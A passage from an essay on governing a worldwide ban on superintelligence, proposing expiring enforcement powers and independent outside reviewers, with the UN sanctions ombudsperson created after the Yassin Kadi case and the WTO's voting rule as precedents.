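A better design might set different rules for when the ban ends and when the powers used to enforce it end. The ban on building superintelligence could continue until governments agreed that specific safety conditions had been met, because ending it too early could be disastrous. Powers to search buildings, track researchers and punish outsiders could expire every few years unless a large majority of members renewed them. Governments would then have to justify keeping these powers, though they might lose a useful one by accident.

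### Outside review

An expiry date works better if someone independent can report that a rule has failed. In 2001, for example, the United Nations Security Council's sanctions committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on its list of suspected terrorists, and governments froze his assets. He could not appeal to any court or independent body at the United Nations. In 2008 the European Union's highest court ruled that the EU regulation applying the sanctions to him had violated his rights.

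The Security Council responded in 2009 by creating an independent ombudsperson to review such cases for the sanctions on al-Qaeda. Since 2011, a name that the ombudsperson recommends removing comes off the list after 60 days unless the whole committee votes to keep it or a member refers the case to the Council. The committee removed Kadi in 2012. The reform took years and covered only one sanctions list, but it made a powerful enforcement body correct some of its mistakes.

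The court that made that correction was outside the United Nations system, and the Security Council could not overrule it. A worldwide AI authority would need a similar outside check. Reviewers could come from countries without a seat on the authority's Council. They could have secure funding and access to secret evidence, and publish their disagreements. If they found that a restriction no longer served its purpose, the restriction could lapse unless every Council member voted to keep it. The World Trade Organization used the same kind of voting rule to stop governments from blocking penalties.

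The United States and China might refuse to give outsiders that much power, particularly over military secrets. Reviewers could be wrong, or give in to pressure from companies that wanted to resume training. A compromise would let reviewers end searches and penalties on their own authority, but allow them only to force a public vote on the ban itself. Scientists would also need legal protection to argue that the ban was mistaken and to publish safety research that supported their case.
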